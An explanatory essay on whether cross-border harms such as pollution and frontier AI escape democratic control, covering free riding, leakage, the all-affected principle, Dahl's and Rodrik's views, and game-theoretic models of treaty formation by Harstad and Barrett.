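# Democratic control of cross-border harms: pollution and frontier AI

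## The claim that cross-border harms escape democratic control

Many activities harm people in other countries. Sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station can drift across a border and fall as acid rain, and carbon dioxide emitted anywhere adds to warming everywhere. The people harmed usually have no vote in the country where the activity takes place, while the voters who could stop it suffer only part of the damage. In 1999 the political theorist Russell Hardin argued that democracies had a good record against domestic pollution but faced far worse prospects against cross-border pollution. Researchers now describe the development of the most capable AI systems in similar terms, since a few countries host most of the work and the harms may occur anywhere.

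### Terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose the activity and receive no payment for it. For example, fumes from a copper smelter might kill the trees in a nearby orchard. The smelter's owner pays for ore, fuel and wages but not for the trees, so copper sells for less than its full cost and the smelter makes too much of it. If the orchard lies across a border, the externality is transnational. The country with the smelter is the source state, and the country with the orchard is a harmed state. Some of the fumes will probably fall on the source state's own farms. If a quarter of the damage happens in the source state, the domestic share of the harm is a quarter.

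Economists usually define a public good as both non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Clean air is both. Air pollution, the example in CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures*, is a public bad: it affects many people at once, and one person's suffering does not reduce anybody else's. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a public bad for the whole world. Just as people can sometimes be excluded from a good, they can sometimes be protected from a bad. The textbook's example is polio, which people could escape once a vaccine existed. A state that can protect its people from a cross-border harm has less need of help from voters abroad.

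A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without exercising any itself. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes when free riding is tempting, and its description fits countries deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions. Each country's benefit depends mainly on what the others cut. Its own cuts are likely to cost it more than it gains from them, and they have little effect on what the others do. A government can then reason that if the others cut, it will get a stable climate without cutting, and if they don't, cutting alone won't produce one. If every government reasons this way, none of them cuts. This is still a free rider problem, even though there is no restraint to benefit from, and it can be as severe in a world with no climate treaty as in one where many countries stay outside a treaty.

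Leakage occurs when one state restrains a harm and some of it reappears elsewhere as a result. The biodiversity body IPBES, which takes its definition from a 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, lists several ways emissions can leak, including through changes in production, prices, land use and trade. For example, a smelter may move abroad to avoid a new rule on fumes. Or it may close, the price of copper may rise, and smelters in other countries may produce more. Leakage is a matter of degree. If a rule removes 100 tonnes of emissions at home and 30 tonnes appear abroad, total emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. The effect of leakage also depends on the pollutant. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but a smelter that moves abroad takes its local smoke with it, so the people who lived beside it may benefit.

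Democratic control is the ability of a public to change or stop an activity through votes, legislatures, courts and regulators answerable to it. A town exercises it when residents elect a council that makes the smelter fit filters. This definition does not specify which public. Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón (1999), in *Outer edges and inner edges*, call it an enduring embarrassment for democratic theory that majority rule cannot answer the question "majority of whom?" One proposed answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In practice electorates stop at borders, so the source state's voters may have complete control over the smelter while the orchard's owner has none. The claim that a harm escapes democratic control means either that the public with the power to stop it has too little reason to, or that this public would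 achieve too little by acting alone.

### Hardin's argument

Hardin's chapter *Democracy and collective bads* (1999), in Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón's collection *Democracy's Edges*, contrasts democracies' records on pollution and poverty. Western democracies were improving their air and water while their economies grew. Many autocratic states were environmental disasters, although people often think such states are better at forcing through difficult policies. Yet democracies, especially the United States, did relatively poorly against poverty and unequal opportunity. Hardin attributes both results to the nature of democracy and the kind of problem involved. He argues that democracy is particularly good at coordination, where people broadly want the same outcome and have to settle on it together, but generally poor at deciding who gains at whose expense.

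Every driver would accept a slightly more expensive, cleaner car in return for clean air, but one car makes no noticeable difference, so each driver keeps the money and the air stays dirty. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, which cites Hardin's work throughout, explains how voting turns this into a coordination problem. The ballot offers cleaner cars for everybody or for nobody, so no driver can vote to make all the others pay while keeping her own money. Anyone who prefers clean air at that price to dirty air for free now has a reason to vote yes. The state then deals with anyone who tries to cheat. Voters must first agree that the good is worth providing, and most of Hardin's argument depends on this condition.

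Hardin's domestic example is Lake Tahoe, where at least most of the relevant population can fairly easily see pollution as a coordination problem. The example is curious because the lake lies on the border between California and Nevada, so pollution from one shore can reach voters in another state. But both states are under the same federal courts and legislature, and voters in both take part in federal elections, so a common government can still address the harm.

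His international examples are acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. He writes that such problems often have massive distributive implications, which would make them difficult even in domestic politics and make them extremely difficult between countries. With acid rain, the upwind country would have to buy filters to protect the downwind country's forests, so many of its voters would be paying for a benefit to people elsewhere. The two populations have no shared vote on the question, and they would want different things if they did.

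Ozone loss is a less obvious fit. It exposes people to ultraviolet radiation whether or not their country makes the damaging chemicals, so each country has some reason of its own to act. The benefits of protection are still unequal, since people with fair skin gain far more from the ozone layer than people with dark skin, according to the 2003 encyclopedia entry. But this division is much less stark than the one between upwind and downwind countries. An analysis by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization distinguishes reciprocal externalities, where states harm one another, from unidirectional ones, where the costs of protection fall mainly on some states and the benefits go to others. Climate change is its main example of a reciprocal externality. The loss of species in tropical forests comes closer to a unidirectional one, since the forest countries would bear most of the cost of conservation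 while richer countries received the benefit. Hardin's argument ought to apply most strongly to the unidirectional cases.

Hardin also argues that restraining a cross-border harm is difficult for democracies, not impossible, so the claim that such harms escape democratic control goes further than he did. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), a chapter in the same book, Robert Dahl answers that they cannot. If he is right, states could get a shared harm under control by handing the problem to an international body, but that control would not be democratic.

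### Six conditions

Hardin's reasoning, together with free riding and leakage, gives a claim with six conditions:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. The source state bears only part of it.
3. The cost of restraint falls at home.
4. Other states can undo the restraint, by hosting the activity or by increasing their own.
5. No authority can bind the states.
6. Governments follow their own voters or organised interests, and not the people harmed abroad.

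In an invented example, filters would cost the source state 40 and prevent damage worth 100, of which 30 would have fallen at home. The world would gain 60, but the source state's people would pay 40 to save 30, so a government that follows them will leave the filters off. If half of the harm fell at home, the filters would save 50 there and be worth buying even for a public that cares nothing about foreigners. But suppose there is also leakage, and half of the prevented damage reappears through activity elsewhere. If it lands in the same places as before, as it would with carbon dioxide, the saving at home drops to 25, which is again less than the filters cost. A partial domestic share therefore prevents restraint only if the saving at home is less than the cost, either because the share is small or because leakage reduces the saving.

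In the version without leakage and with 30 of the damage at home, the harmed states would gain 70 from the filters and the source state would lose 10, so a payment of 20 from abroad would leave everyone better off. Condition 5 is the reason to doubt that this bargain will hold. Two firms could rely on a court to enforce their contract, but according to the FAO analysis, no third party can enforce an agreement between states. An injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or bear the punishment if it loses. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and keeping it is in each member's own interest. Economists have built formal models of free riding around that constraint.

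Condition 6 is the most political of the six and perhaps the easiest to take for granted. Voters may care about people across the border, and a government that follows its voters will then give those people some weight. Organised interests can push policy either way, since the smelter's owners will lobby against filters and the company that makes filters will lobby for them. The condition can also hold in autocracies, because an autocrat can ignore foreigners too. Hardin adds that democracy's advantage in dealing with pollution at home may not carry over to pollution that lands abroad.

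### Why frontier AI may fit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing computer code, answering scientific questions and producing images. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers on very large datasets. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that developing a state-of-the-art system costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Few countries host such work. The report attributes 64.5%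 of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. It counts a model as notable if it is historically significant, widely used or expensive to train, or meets certain other criteria.

Like pollution, harms from AI can cross borders. Bengio and colleagues write that developers often build a system in one jurisdiction for use in others, and that harms may occur outside the country where the system was built or trained (conditions 1 and 2). Safety measures could slow a country's own AI development (condition 3), and governments may be especially reluctant to accept this if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures. Firms may also relocate to avoid stricter rules, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage. This reluctance and relocation are both versions of condition 4. Bengio and colleagues add that without strong international coordination, countries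 will find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities, a mild statement of condition 5. Governments also increasingly view AI as a matter of national economic and strategic importance (condition 6). Other recent work describes the same structure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds a persistent mismatch between the scale of slow, diffuse risks and the incentives of individual states.

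### What would count against the claim

The claim would fail for a given harm if the source state had enough at stake to restrain the activity for its own sake. It would have enough at stake if a large share of the harm fell at home, and it might if there were few source states. According to the current encyclopedia entry on free riding, contributing can serve one's own interests when contributors are few and the good is important. Only a handful of countries are at the frontier of AI, so restraint by any one of them could make a visible difference, whereas most countries could not make a visible difference by cutting their own carbon emissions. Low leakage would also count against the claim, as would voters who accept burdens at home to spare people abroad. A harmed state can also sometimes defend its people directly, or use a market-access rule, which binds any firm that sells or operates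 in its territory, wherever the firm's machines are.

Treaties are harder to interpret as evidence. The FAO analysis counted more than 140 international environmental agreements by the early 1990s, and about 150 countries signed each of the two conventions on climate and biological diversity in 1992. These signatures prove little, because governments may have promised only what they would have done anyway. An agreement counts against the claim to the extent that its members reduce harm more than they would have without it. The lack of an agreement is also ambiguous. Where restraint is expensive and the harm is small, states would do little even if they cooperated fully, so little is lost when they don't. Coordination also has drawbacks, and Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between countries with different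 values.

The speed of a harm may matter as much as its location. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that some risks give states strong incentives to coordinate urgently because the consequences of doing nothing are immediately apparent, although the sensitivity of such events also tempts states to act alone. If states do cooperate after sudden, visible disasters, the claim that cross-border harms escape democratic control would hold mainly for gradual harms.

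Weak public control over AI may also have causes unrelated to borders. Bengio and colleagues list several. Developers know things about their systems that legislators do not. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws typically take years. Companies that spend heavily on safety may lose customers to less cautious domestic competitors. These obstacles would exist even if AI's harms stayed within one country, so a public's having little control over AI is weak evidence that cross-border harms escape democratic control. Better evidence would be that control is weaker when the harm falls abroad than when it falls at home, or that governments hold back because of what other states would do.

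## Who should have a say when a decision harms people abroad

The orchard owner in the earlier example has no vote in the country with the smelter. Some political theorists think she is entitled to a say in decisions that affect her. Others think a government owes a vote only to people who have to obey it.

### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle appeals to an intuition that *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) describes as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life. Many scholars trace the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, whose wording gives everyone "affected by the decisions of a government" a "right to participate in that government" (quoted in Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*). Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw several problems with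 it.

One problem is that the electorate would change with each decision. Three people in the same city might have a similar stake in its schools but very different stakes in its zoning rules, so perhaps all three should vote on schools and only one on zoning. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle can therefore take votes away as well as give them. A resident of the smelter's country who lives far from the smelter might lose her vote on filters. Dahl's wording avoids this by giving everyone affected a share in the whole government, but then the orchard's owner would also vote on the smelter country's schools.

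Dahl also noticed that the principle seems to favour votes in proportion to effect, which might give more votes to people who pay more tax. Equal votes, however, ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose that 1,000 people near the smelter each gain $10 if it runs without filters, and 100 orchard owners across the border each lose $500. With one vote each, the vote is 1,000 to 100 against filters, even though the damage is five times the gain. Weighting votes by the money at stake would reverse the result, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and both sides would have reason to exaggerate them. Fung and Gray reply that something like proportional influence already exists, since parents have more say in a school's parent–teacher association than their neighbours do. Dahl counted 1,467 separate political entities in the New York metropolitan region. But these associations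 and political entities have fairly stable memberships, so nobody has to work out who belongs for each new decision.

Dahl's last objection came from a friend in Latin America, who said half seriously that his people should take part in US elections because US politics affected his country so much. Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this. Fung and Gray think the proposal is absurd in one way, because it would add billions of people to the US electorate and leave each American's vote worth very little. They also think many people abroad have good cause to complain about US military, economic and environmental policy. The problem of such a large electorate is a reason not to give all these people a vote, but it doesn't address their complaints.

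### Votes only for those subject to a government

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which a government owes a say to everyone subject to its authority. Fung and Gray connect it to a tradition going back to Locke and Rousseau, in which citizens' political rights are part of what makes it legitimate for governments to force people to obey. Dahl's later work is close to this view. In his lecture *The Past and the Future of Democracy* (1999), he says a democratic state must give full political rights to all, or at least most, of the adults who live permanently under its jurisdiction.

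This principle avoids most of Dahl's difficulties. The electorate is reasonably stable, everyone in it must obey the same laws, and Latin Americans have no claim to vote in US elections. But the principle still needs an account of what being subject to a law means. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, look for the most credible account and conclude that even that one has problems. For cross-border pollution, the more obvious difficulty is that a state can do great damage to people without giving them orders. The pollution that the smelter's government permits kills the orchard owner's trees, though that government does not command her to do anything.

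Defenders of a narrow electorate can say that the orchard's owner has a complaint about justice, but that a vote is the wrong remedy. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, doubts that votes reliably protect people's important interests. A minority may be outvoted, and voters in a continental or global electorate may lack the information and media needed to use their votes well. She also worries that outsiders who don't share a group's values could undermine its ability to govern itself. Laura Valentini, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, thinks political decisions should almost always take affected interests into account, but that being affected does not by itself entitle anyone to decide. As a foreigner living in Britain, Valentini had no vote in the Brexit referendum. She argues that she was owed some influence because she contributed to the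 cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. The orchard's owner has probably contributed nothing to the smelter's country, so on Valentini's view that country's government should consider the owner's losses without necessarily giving her a vote.

### Everyone who might be affected, and influence short of a vote

The philosopher Robert Goodin goes much further than Dahl. In Fung and Gray's summary, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He counts possible effects because the actual effects cannot be used to choose the electorate beforehand. Whether a decision about filters affects the orchard depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who may vote. But almost any important decision could affect almost anyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the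 only coherent one, and argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to settle where one democratic unit should end and another begin.

People abroad can also have weaker forms of influence. Fung and Gray mention protests, newspaper articles and the right to speak at a city council or the United Nations. A law can also require decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people's interests. For example, the smelter's government might have to notify the orchard's owner, hear her evidence and publish an estimate of the damage before issuing a permit. None of this would dilute anyone's vote. But if the government could still issue the permit, the procedure would help her only if officials or voters cared about what they learned, or if a court could overturn a decision that ignored the evidence.

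Fung and Gray's main example comes from Neal Stephenson's 2021 novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas uses a huge gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere. The sulphur cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight. This is a form of solar geoengineering, which real scientists are researching. Some places get a milder climate or escape flooding from the sea, while others get worse storms. Neither Texas nor the federal government stops the billionaire. Fung and Gray ask what should happen if the United States were well governed and its people supported the project because they expected to gain from it.

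Under the all-subjected principle, the American public could approve the project without giving people in other countries a vote. Dahl's version of the all-affected principle would let those people take part in the US government's decision to allow it. But Dahl's wording covers only governments, and in the novel the government hardly makes a decision. Other contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend the principle to companies, charities and individuals. Under that extension, the billionaire himself would owe the rest of the world a say.

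If everyone affected had an equal vote, nearly the whole world would vote, including people who expected better weather. The 5 billion people who stood to gain a little could outvote the 3 billion who stood to lose a lot. Giving people votes in proportion to their stake might stop the project, but someone would first have to estimate how much a change in the world's weather would harm each person. Goodin's version would call for a vote even if the gun might never be fired. A duty to review effects abroad would be far easier to adopt, but it would leave the choice with the Americans. In the novel, the losing countries have no democratic way to influence the project, so several send spies and one sends soldiers.

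### Dahl's dilemma

Widening the electorate also raises Dahl's dilemma, which is that a larger democracy can deal with more of its citizens' problems but gives each citizen less influence. In a town of 10,000 voters, a few hundred people could decide the council election, and the council can make the town's own smelter fit filters. But it has no power over a smelter upwind in another country. A government covering both places could regulate both smelters, but if it had 100 million voters, a few hundred of them would rarely decide an election.

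Democracies have grown in scale before. According to Dahl's lecture, people generally thought for more than two thousand years that popular government could work only in small units such as city-states. Many of the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 knew they were going against this view. By the 1830s the United States had shown that democracy could work on a larger scale, but only with elected legislatures, political parties and many private associations. Dahl asks whether people a century from now will think national democracy as obsolete as the city-state seems today.

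Dahl doubted that international bodies would become democratic in the same way. In the lecture, he predicts that political and bureaucratic elites will continue to govern them by bargaining, within very wide limits set by treaties. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), an economist finds his pessimism convincing and adds that member states often differ enormously in population and are usually not all democracies. This makes it unclear what democratic government of such a body would mean under any voting rule.

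Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, think this pessimism rests on comparing international bodies with an idealised picture of democracy at home. They define democracy as the ability of a people as a whole to govern itself, on due reflection, over the long run. Voting and participation are only part of this, and modern democracies already leave many decisions to courts and central banks. A public that refuses to make binding agreements keeps its formal independence but has no influence over foreign policies that harm it. If two countries agree to limit fumes from their smelters, each gives up some freedom over its own smelters but gains some control over its neighbour's.

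They also argue that international bodies can improve politics at home by weakening special interests, protecting rights and providing better information. Their main example of weakening special interests is trade, where a few protected firms may lobby harder than the millions of consumers who pay higher prices. The information argument is more relevant to pollution, because voters can hardly object to a harm they don't know about. International scientific assessments helped produce wide agreement on phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave policymakers the most authoritative information available on warming.

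This is only a partial answer to Dahl. Keohane and colleagues limit their claim to whether publics in democracies can control their own governments, and set aside whether powerful countries dominate weak ones. A treaty could therefore improve democracy in the smelter's country but do little for the orchard's country. They also describe cases in which international bodies made matters worse. In 1991 a panel under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, ruled against a US law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing. The ruling implied that a country could not restrict imports to protect the environment outside its territory. In this case a public cared about harm beyond its borders, and an international body ruled against the law that addressed it. Protests kept the ruling from taking effect, and a 1998 trade decision on sea turtles was much more favourable to environmental protection.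 Keohane and colleagues take this as evidence that public pressure can often correct such bodies. But the pressure came from well-organised groups in rich democracies, and people elsewhere may find it much harder to apply.

### Which spillovers need common rules

The economist Dani Rodrik is more sceptical of international rules. In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (2020), he points out that almost every national policy affects foreigners somehow. A lower speed limit reduces demand for oil and so changes its price for everyone. If any effect abroad justified an international rule, national democracies would have little left to decide. He therefore reserves binding global rules for global public goods and "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies. Such policies benefit a country only to the extent that they harm others, and they leave the world as a whole worse off. Examples include restricting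 exports of a rare metal to force up its price and running a tax haven only to help foreign companies avoid tax.

Greenhouse gases are his standard case of a global public bad, and his model explains why. Let *a* be how strictly a country controls its emissions, *G* the benefit to the climate from all countries' controls, and *γ* the country's relative size, with the sizes of all countries adding up to 1. The effect of slightly stricter controls on the country's own welfare *u* is:

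*du/da = ∂u/∂a + γ × ∂u/∂G*

The term ∂u/∂a is the direct effect at home, which is negative because controls are costly. The rest is the country's own gain from a better climate. For a small country, γ is close to zero, so this gain almost disappears and the government keeps its controls as weak as it can. In trade policy, by contrast, Rodrik argues that a small country does best with free trade whatever other countries do, so no global rule is needed to make it trade freely. The formula also suggests that a large country could have reason to restrain its own emissions, since its γ is well above zero.

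The logic of Rodrik's argument supports a common rule for acid rain, although only the countries that share the air need to join. Acid rain doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories. It harms a region, not the whole world, so it isn't a global public bad. It isn't strictly a beggar-thy-neighbour policy either, because the smelter would earn just as much if the wind carried its fumes out to sea. But his reasons for leaving other policies to national governments don't apply. He would leave a policy alone if it caused no global inefficiency, or if the country that adopted it paid most of the economic cost. Unfiltered fumes can cause far more damage than filters would cost, and the neighbour may suffer most of it. He also accepts that governments can sometimes strike a bargain when the losses abroad exceed the benefits at home. Pollution that stays mostly within one country would remain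 a national matter.

Rodrik argues that the United States misjudged its own interests when it regulated finance laxly before the 2008 crisis, since it was among the first countries to suffer. This reasoning may be useful for frontier AI. If an accident would mostly harm the AI developer's own country, better national regulation might also be enough, but if most of the harm would fall abroad, the case would be closer to acid rain. Rodrik himself says only that US–China competition in digital technologies might create new beggar-thy-neighbour policies.

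Rodrik also disagrees with Keohane and colleagues about special interests. He thinks lobbies can capture international negotiations as easily as national ones, and notes that drug companies and their industry association spend the most on lobbying over US trade policy. He adds that democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. This is a good reason to let a public harm itself, but a much weaker one when the mistake harms people who had no part in it. For most policies, he would limit international obligations to procedural ones, such as transparency, the use of scientific evidence and the representation of people with a stake in the decision. These duties resemble the weaker forms of the all-affected principle, but Rodrik wants to improve debate within each country and doesn't propose that foreigners take part.

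### Being unable to reach a harm and being indifferent to it

When fumes from a smelter damage an orchard across the border, people in the orchard's country have no power over the smelter, and people in the smelter's country may not care enough about foreign trees to use the power they have. These two problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. People without power over the smelter need a treaty, legal standing in the other country or some leverage over the firm, such as a market-access rule. People who are indifferent need a reason to act, which might be a payment from abroad, evidence that the fumes also harm them, or concern for the people across the border.

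It can be hard to tell from a government's inaction whether its voters are indifferent to a harm or unable to prevent it. Voters in the smelter's country might care deeply about the orchard but expect the smelter to move elsewhere if they regulate it. They too would then be unable to prevent the harm, and appeals to their conscience would achieve little. If the obstacle is indifference, giving the orchard's owner a vote might not save her trees, because the smelter's neighbours could still outvote her.

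## Models of states and voters that share a pollutant

Formal models can separate a government's indifference to a foreign harm from its inability to prevent it, because the modeller specifies what each government wants and then works out what it will do. The simplest models treat a state as a single actor that cares only about its own people. Others add voters, legislatures and lobbies. Some of these additions make cooperation harder, and some make it easier.

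### Ten states that share the air

The economist Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, uses one small model for both purposes. Each of *n* states chooses how much to cut its pollution. A state that cuts by *x*, when all the states together cut by *X*, gets the payoff:

*u = aX − (k + x)²/2*

The number *a* is the value to each state of one unit of cuts, wherever the cut takes place. The rest of the formula is the cost of the state's own cuts. Because of the square, each unit costs more than the last. A high *k* means that even the first unit is expensive, and a negative *k* means that the first cuts bring local benefits.

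A state acting alone keeps cutting until another unit would cost it more than *a*, which gives *x = a − k*. But each unit is worth *a* to all *n* states, so the best cut for them together is *x = na − k*.

Suppose there are ten states, with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0. Acting alone, each state cuts 1, the total is 10, and each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they cooperate fully, each cuts 10, the total is 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50. Every state prefers full cooperation to everyone acting alone.

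But no state has to take part. Suppose *m* of the ten states sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while the outsiders continue to cut 1 each. Each member then cuts *m*.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
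| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A state that leaves a group of four saves 7.5 in costs. It loses the benefit of 6 units of cuts, because it cuts 3 less itself and the three remaining members each cut 1 less, so it gains 1.5 overall. In general, a state that leaves a group of *m* gains (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2, which is positive for any group larger than three. The third member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so even a group of three holds together only if an indifferent state joins. With three members, the ten states get 143 in total, compared with 95 if they all act alone and 500 if they all cooperate, so the treaty closes about 12% of the gap between acting alone and full cooperation.

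With only two states, full cooperation holds. Each gets 1.5 without a treaty and 2 with one, and if either leaves, no treaty remains for it to benefit from. With 200 states, a treaty of three closes only about 0.03% of the gap in total payoff between no treaty and full cooperation.

But the few states that pollute may not be the only ones harmed. Suppose that ten states suffer from the pollution but only two produce it. The two polluters can sustain a treaty under which each cuts 2 instead of 1. The best cut for all ten states would be 10 by each polluter, but the treaty takes no account of the other eight. Few countries develop frontier AI, so an agreement among them might be fairly easy to sustain, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

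Harstad notes that the limit of three can change a lot with the exact shape of the costs and benefits, and that some real coalitions are much larger. In a companion chapter (*On International Cooperation*, 2024), Harstad also lets states invest in clean technology over time. States tend to invest too little before a negotiation, because a state that can already cut pollution cheaply will have to accept a tougher target. If too few states join, the members may prefer a short treaty, hoping that more will join the next one. A short treaty means that everyone soon faces another negotiation, with low investment before it. That prospect makes staying out less attractive, so the coalition can be larger.

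### Why large treaties may achieve little

Joining a treaty and keeping it are separate problems. In the ten-state example, a state that secretly cuts 1 when it promised 10 gets 90.5 that year instead of 50. If the others find out and stop cooperating for good, it gets 9.5 in every later year. So it gains 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 a year. Let *δ* be the value a government places on next year's payoff relative to this year's, and let *q* be the chance that the others detect the cheating. The state keeps its promise if:

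*q ≥ 1/δ − 1*

A government with *δ* = 0.8 keeps its promise if the chance of detection is at least 25%. This condition doesn't depend on the number of members, so a treaty among ten governments looks as easy to enforce as a treaty between two.

But the threat behind this result may not be credible. After one state cheats, the other nine can carry out the threat and get 9.5 each, or keep cooperating without the cheat, cut 9 each, and get 41.5 each. They would probably keep cooperating, so the threat would do little to deter a state that expects this.

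Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, builds this objection into a model. States can meet and renegotiate, so they won't carry out a punishment that they would all rather cancel. Each of *N* identical states either cooperates or doesn't. If *z* states cooperate, a state that doesn't cooperate gets *bz*, and one that does gets *dz − c*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating. The punishment is roughly proportionate: a state that cheated for a year must cooperate for a year while the others don't. During that year, each of the others gets *b* from the cheat's efforts. If they forgave the cheat at once, they would each get *dN − c*. They are therefore willing to punish only if *b* is at least as large as *dN − c*, so full cooperation holds only if:

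*N ≤ (b + c)/d*

All states can sustain cooperation only if each state's payoff from full cooperation is no larger than what it gains from one other state's cooperation. If *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, all of 150 states can cooperate, but each pays 149 for a benefit of 150 and is better off by only 1. If *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, full cooperation would make each of the 150 states better off by 446, but no more than two states can sustain cooperation.

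Barrett then assumes that states always keep the treaties they sign, and finds exactly the same limit when *b* equals *d*. So in his model the main obstacle is getting states to join, and better monitoring of members wouldn't remove it. This fits his earlier article, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which found in two different models that treaties do little when many countries share the resource. A VoxEU column summarises the prediction as a choice between broad but shallow treaties and deep but narrow ones.

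Barrett measures a treaty's gains against what states would do without it, so a treaty can add little even when the problem is serious. He argues that industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have banned them alone. On his account, the treaty was needed mainly to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside it.

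His model is limited because it assumes identical states and doesn't do much to show whether they could sustain something short of full cooperation. A treaty that requires modest cuts may do better than one that requires the ideal cuts. In the ten-state example, if every state cut 3 units, each would get a payoff of 25.5. That would close about 40% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, but the states would need some other incentive to stay in the treaty.

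Several small treaties might also help. The VoxEU column reports a study by Osmani and Tol in which a second treaty improved welfare noticeably when there were few states, but only slightly when there were many. The column concludes that separate treaties might help with regional problems such as acid rain but not with climate change.

### Leakage and trade penalties

The ten-state example leaves out leakage, because a unit of cuts is always worth 1, however much the other states cut. In practice, an extra tonne of pollution may do more damage when the air is already dirty. One state's cuts then reduce the damage from another tonne, which gives other states less reason to limit their own pollution.

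Harstad gives a formula for this response. Suppose each extra tonne raises the damage done by the next tonne by *s*, and each extra tonne a state emits lowers the benefit it gets from the next by *t*. When one state cuts its emissions by a tonne, another raises its own by *s*/(*s* + *t*) tonnes. If *s* is 1 and *t* is 3, the second state emits an extra quarter of a tonne. If every tonne does the same damage, *s* is zero and there is no leakage of this kind.

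Markets also cause leakage. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) point out that a carbon tax in one country reduces that country's demand for oil and gas, which lowers their world price and leads other countries to burn more. In the ten-state example, a state that expects increases elsewhere to offset 30% of its cuts gains only 0.7 from each unit it cuts, so on its own it cuts 0.7 units instead of 1.

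Trade penalties might reduce both leakage and free riding. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. The European Union's border carbon charge is related, but it depends on the carbon emitted in making the goods, not on club membership.

In the model, if the members cut as much as is best for the group, such a penalty would have to be at least 31.5, because that is what the tenth state gains by leaving. This is more than three times its payoff of 9.5 when every state acts alone. If the club instead asks each state for a cut of only 2, and the others keep to that whether or not one leaves, a state gains only 0.5 by leaving. A penalty of 0.5 would then keep all ten in, and each would get 18 instead of 9.5.

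Tariffs may also be more credible than a threat to pollute. The nine loyal members hurt themselves badly if they stop cutting pollution to punish the tenth. A tariff raises prices for their own consumers, but brings in revenue and protects their firms from cheaper competitors. This depends mainly on the club's market being large enough for exclusion to hurt, and on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs of their own.

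### When the harm at home is enough

So far, each of the ten states has received a tenth of the benefit of its own cuts. Harstad also considers cuts that are worth more at home than abroad. Suppose a unit of cuts is still worth 10 in total, but half of the benefit stays in the state that makes the cut. Acting alone, each state now cuts 5 instead of 1. This closes about 69% of the gap without any treaty, far more than a treaty of three states closes when the benefits are spread evenly.

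Recent estimates suggest that very large economies may have enough at stake in climate change to act alone. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) estimate the domestic cost of carbon, the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to the country or region that emits it. They put it at $226 per tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. With the conventional method, their estimates are only $22 and $28.

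They then compare these costs with the price of cutting emissions. Because the cuts would happen gradually until 2050, they lower the figures to $182 and $174. At those values, the United States would benefit from eliminating 86% of its emissions, and the European Union 84%, even if no other country did anything. Conventional estimates would justify cutting only about 30% and 32%, and a 23% cut would be worthwhile even if climate change did no harm.

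The difference comes from how they measure damage. Conventional studies compare a country's economic output in years when it was unusually warm or cool, which leaves out any effect that a warmer planet has on all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead use natural variations in global temperature, which are closely linked to droughts, heat waves and storms. In their longer article, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2026), they find that one degree of warming lowers world output by over 20% in the long run. They estimate the harm to the whole world at more than $1,200 a tonne (95% confidence interval $399 to $2,015), compared with $149 using the conventional method.

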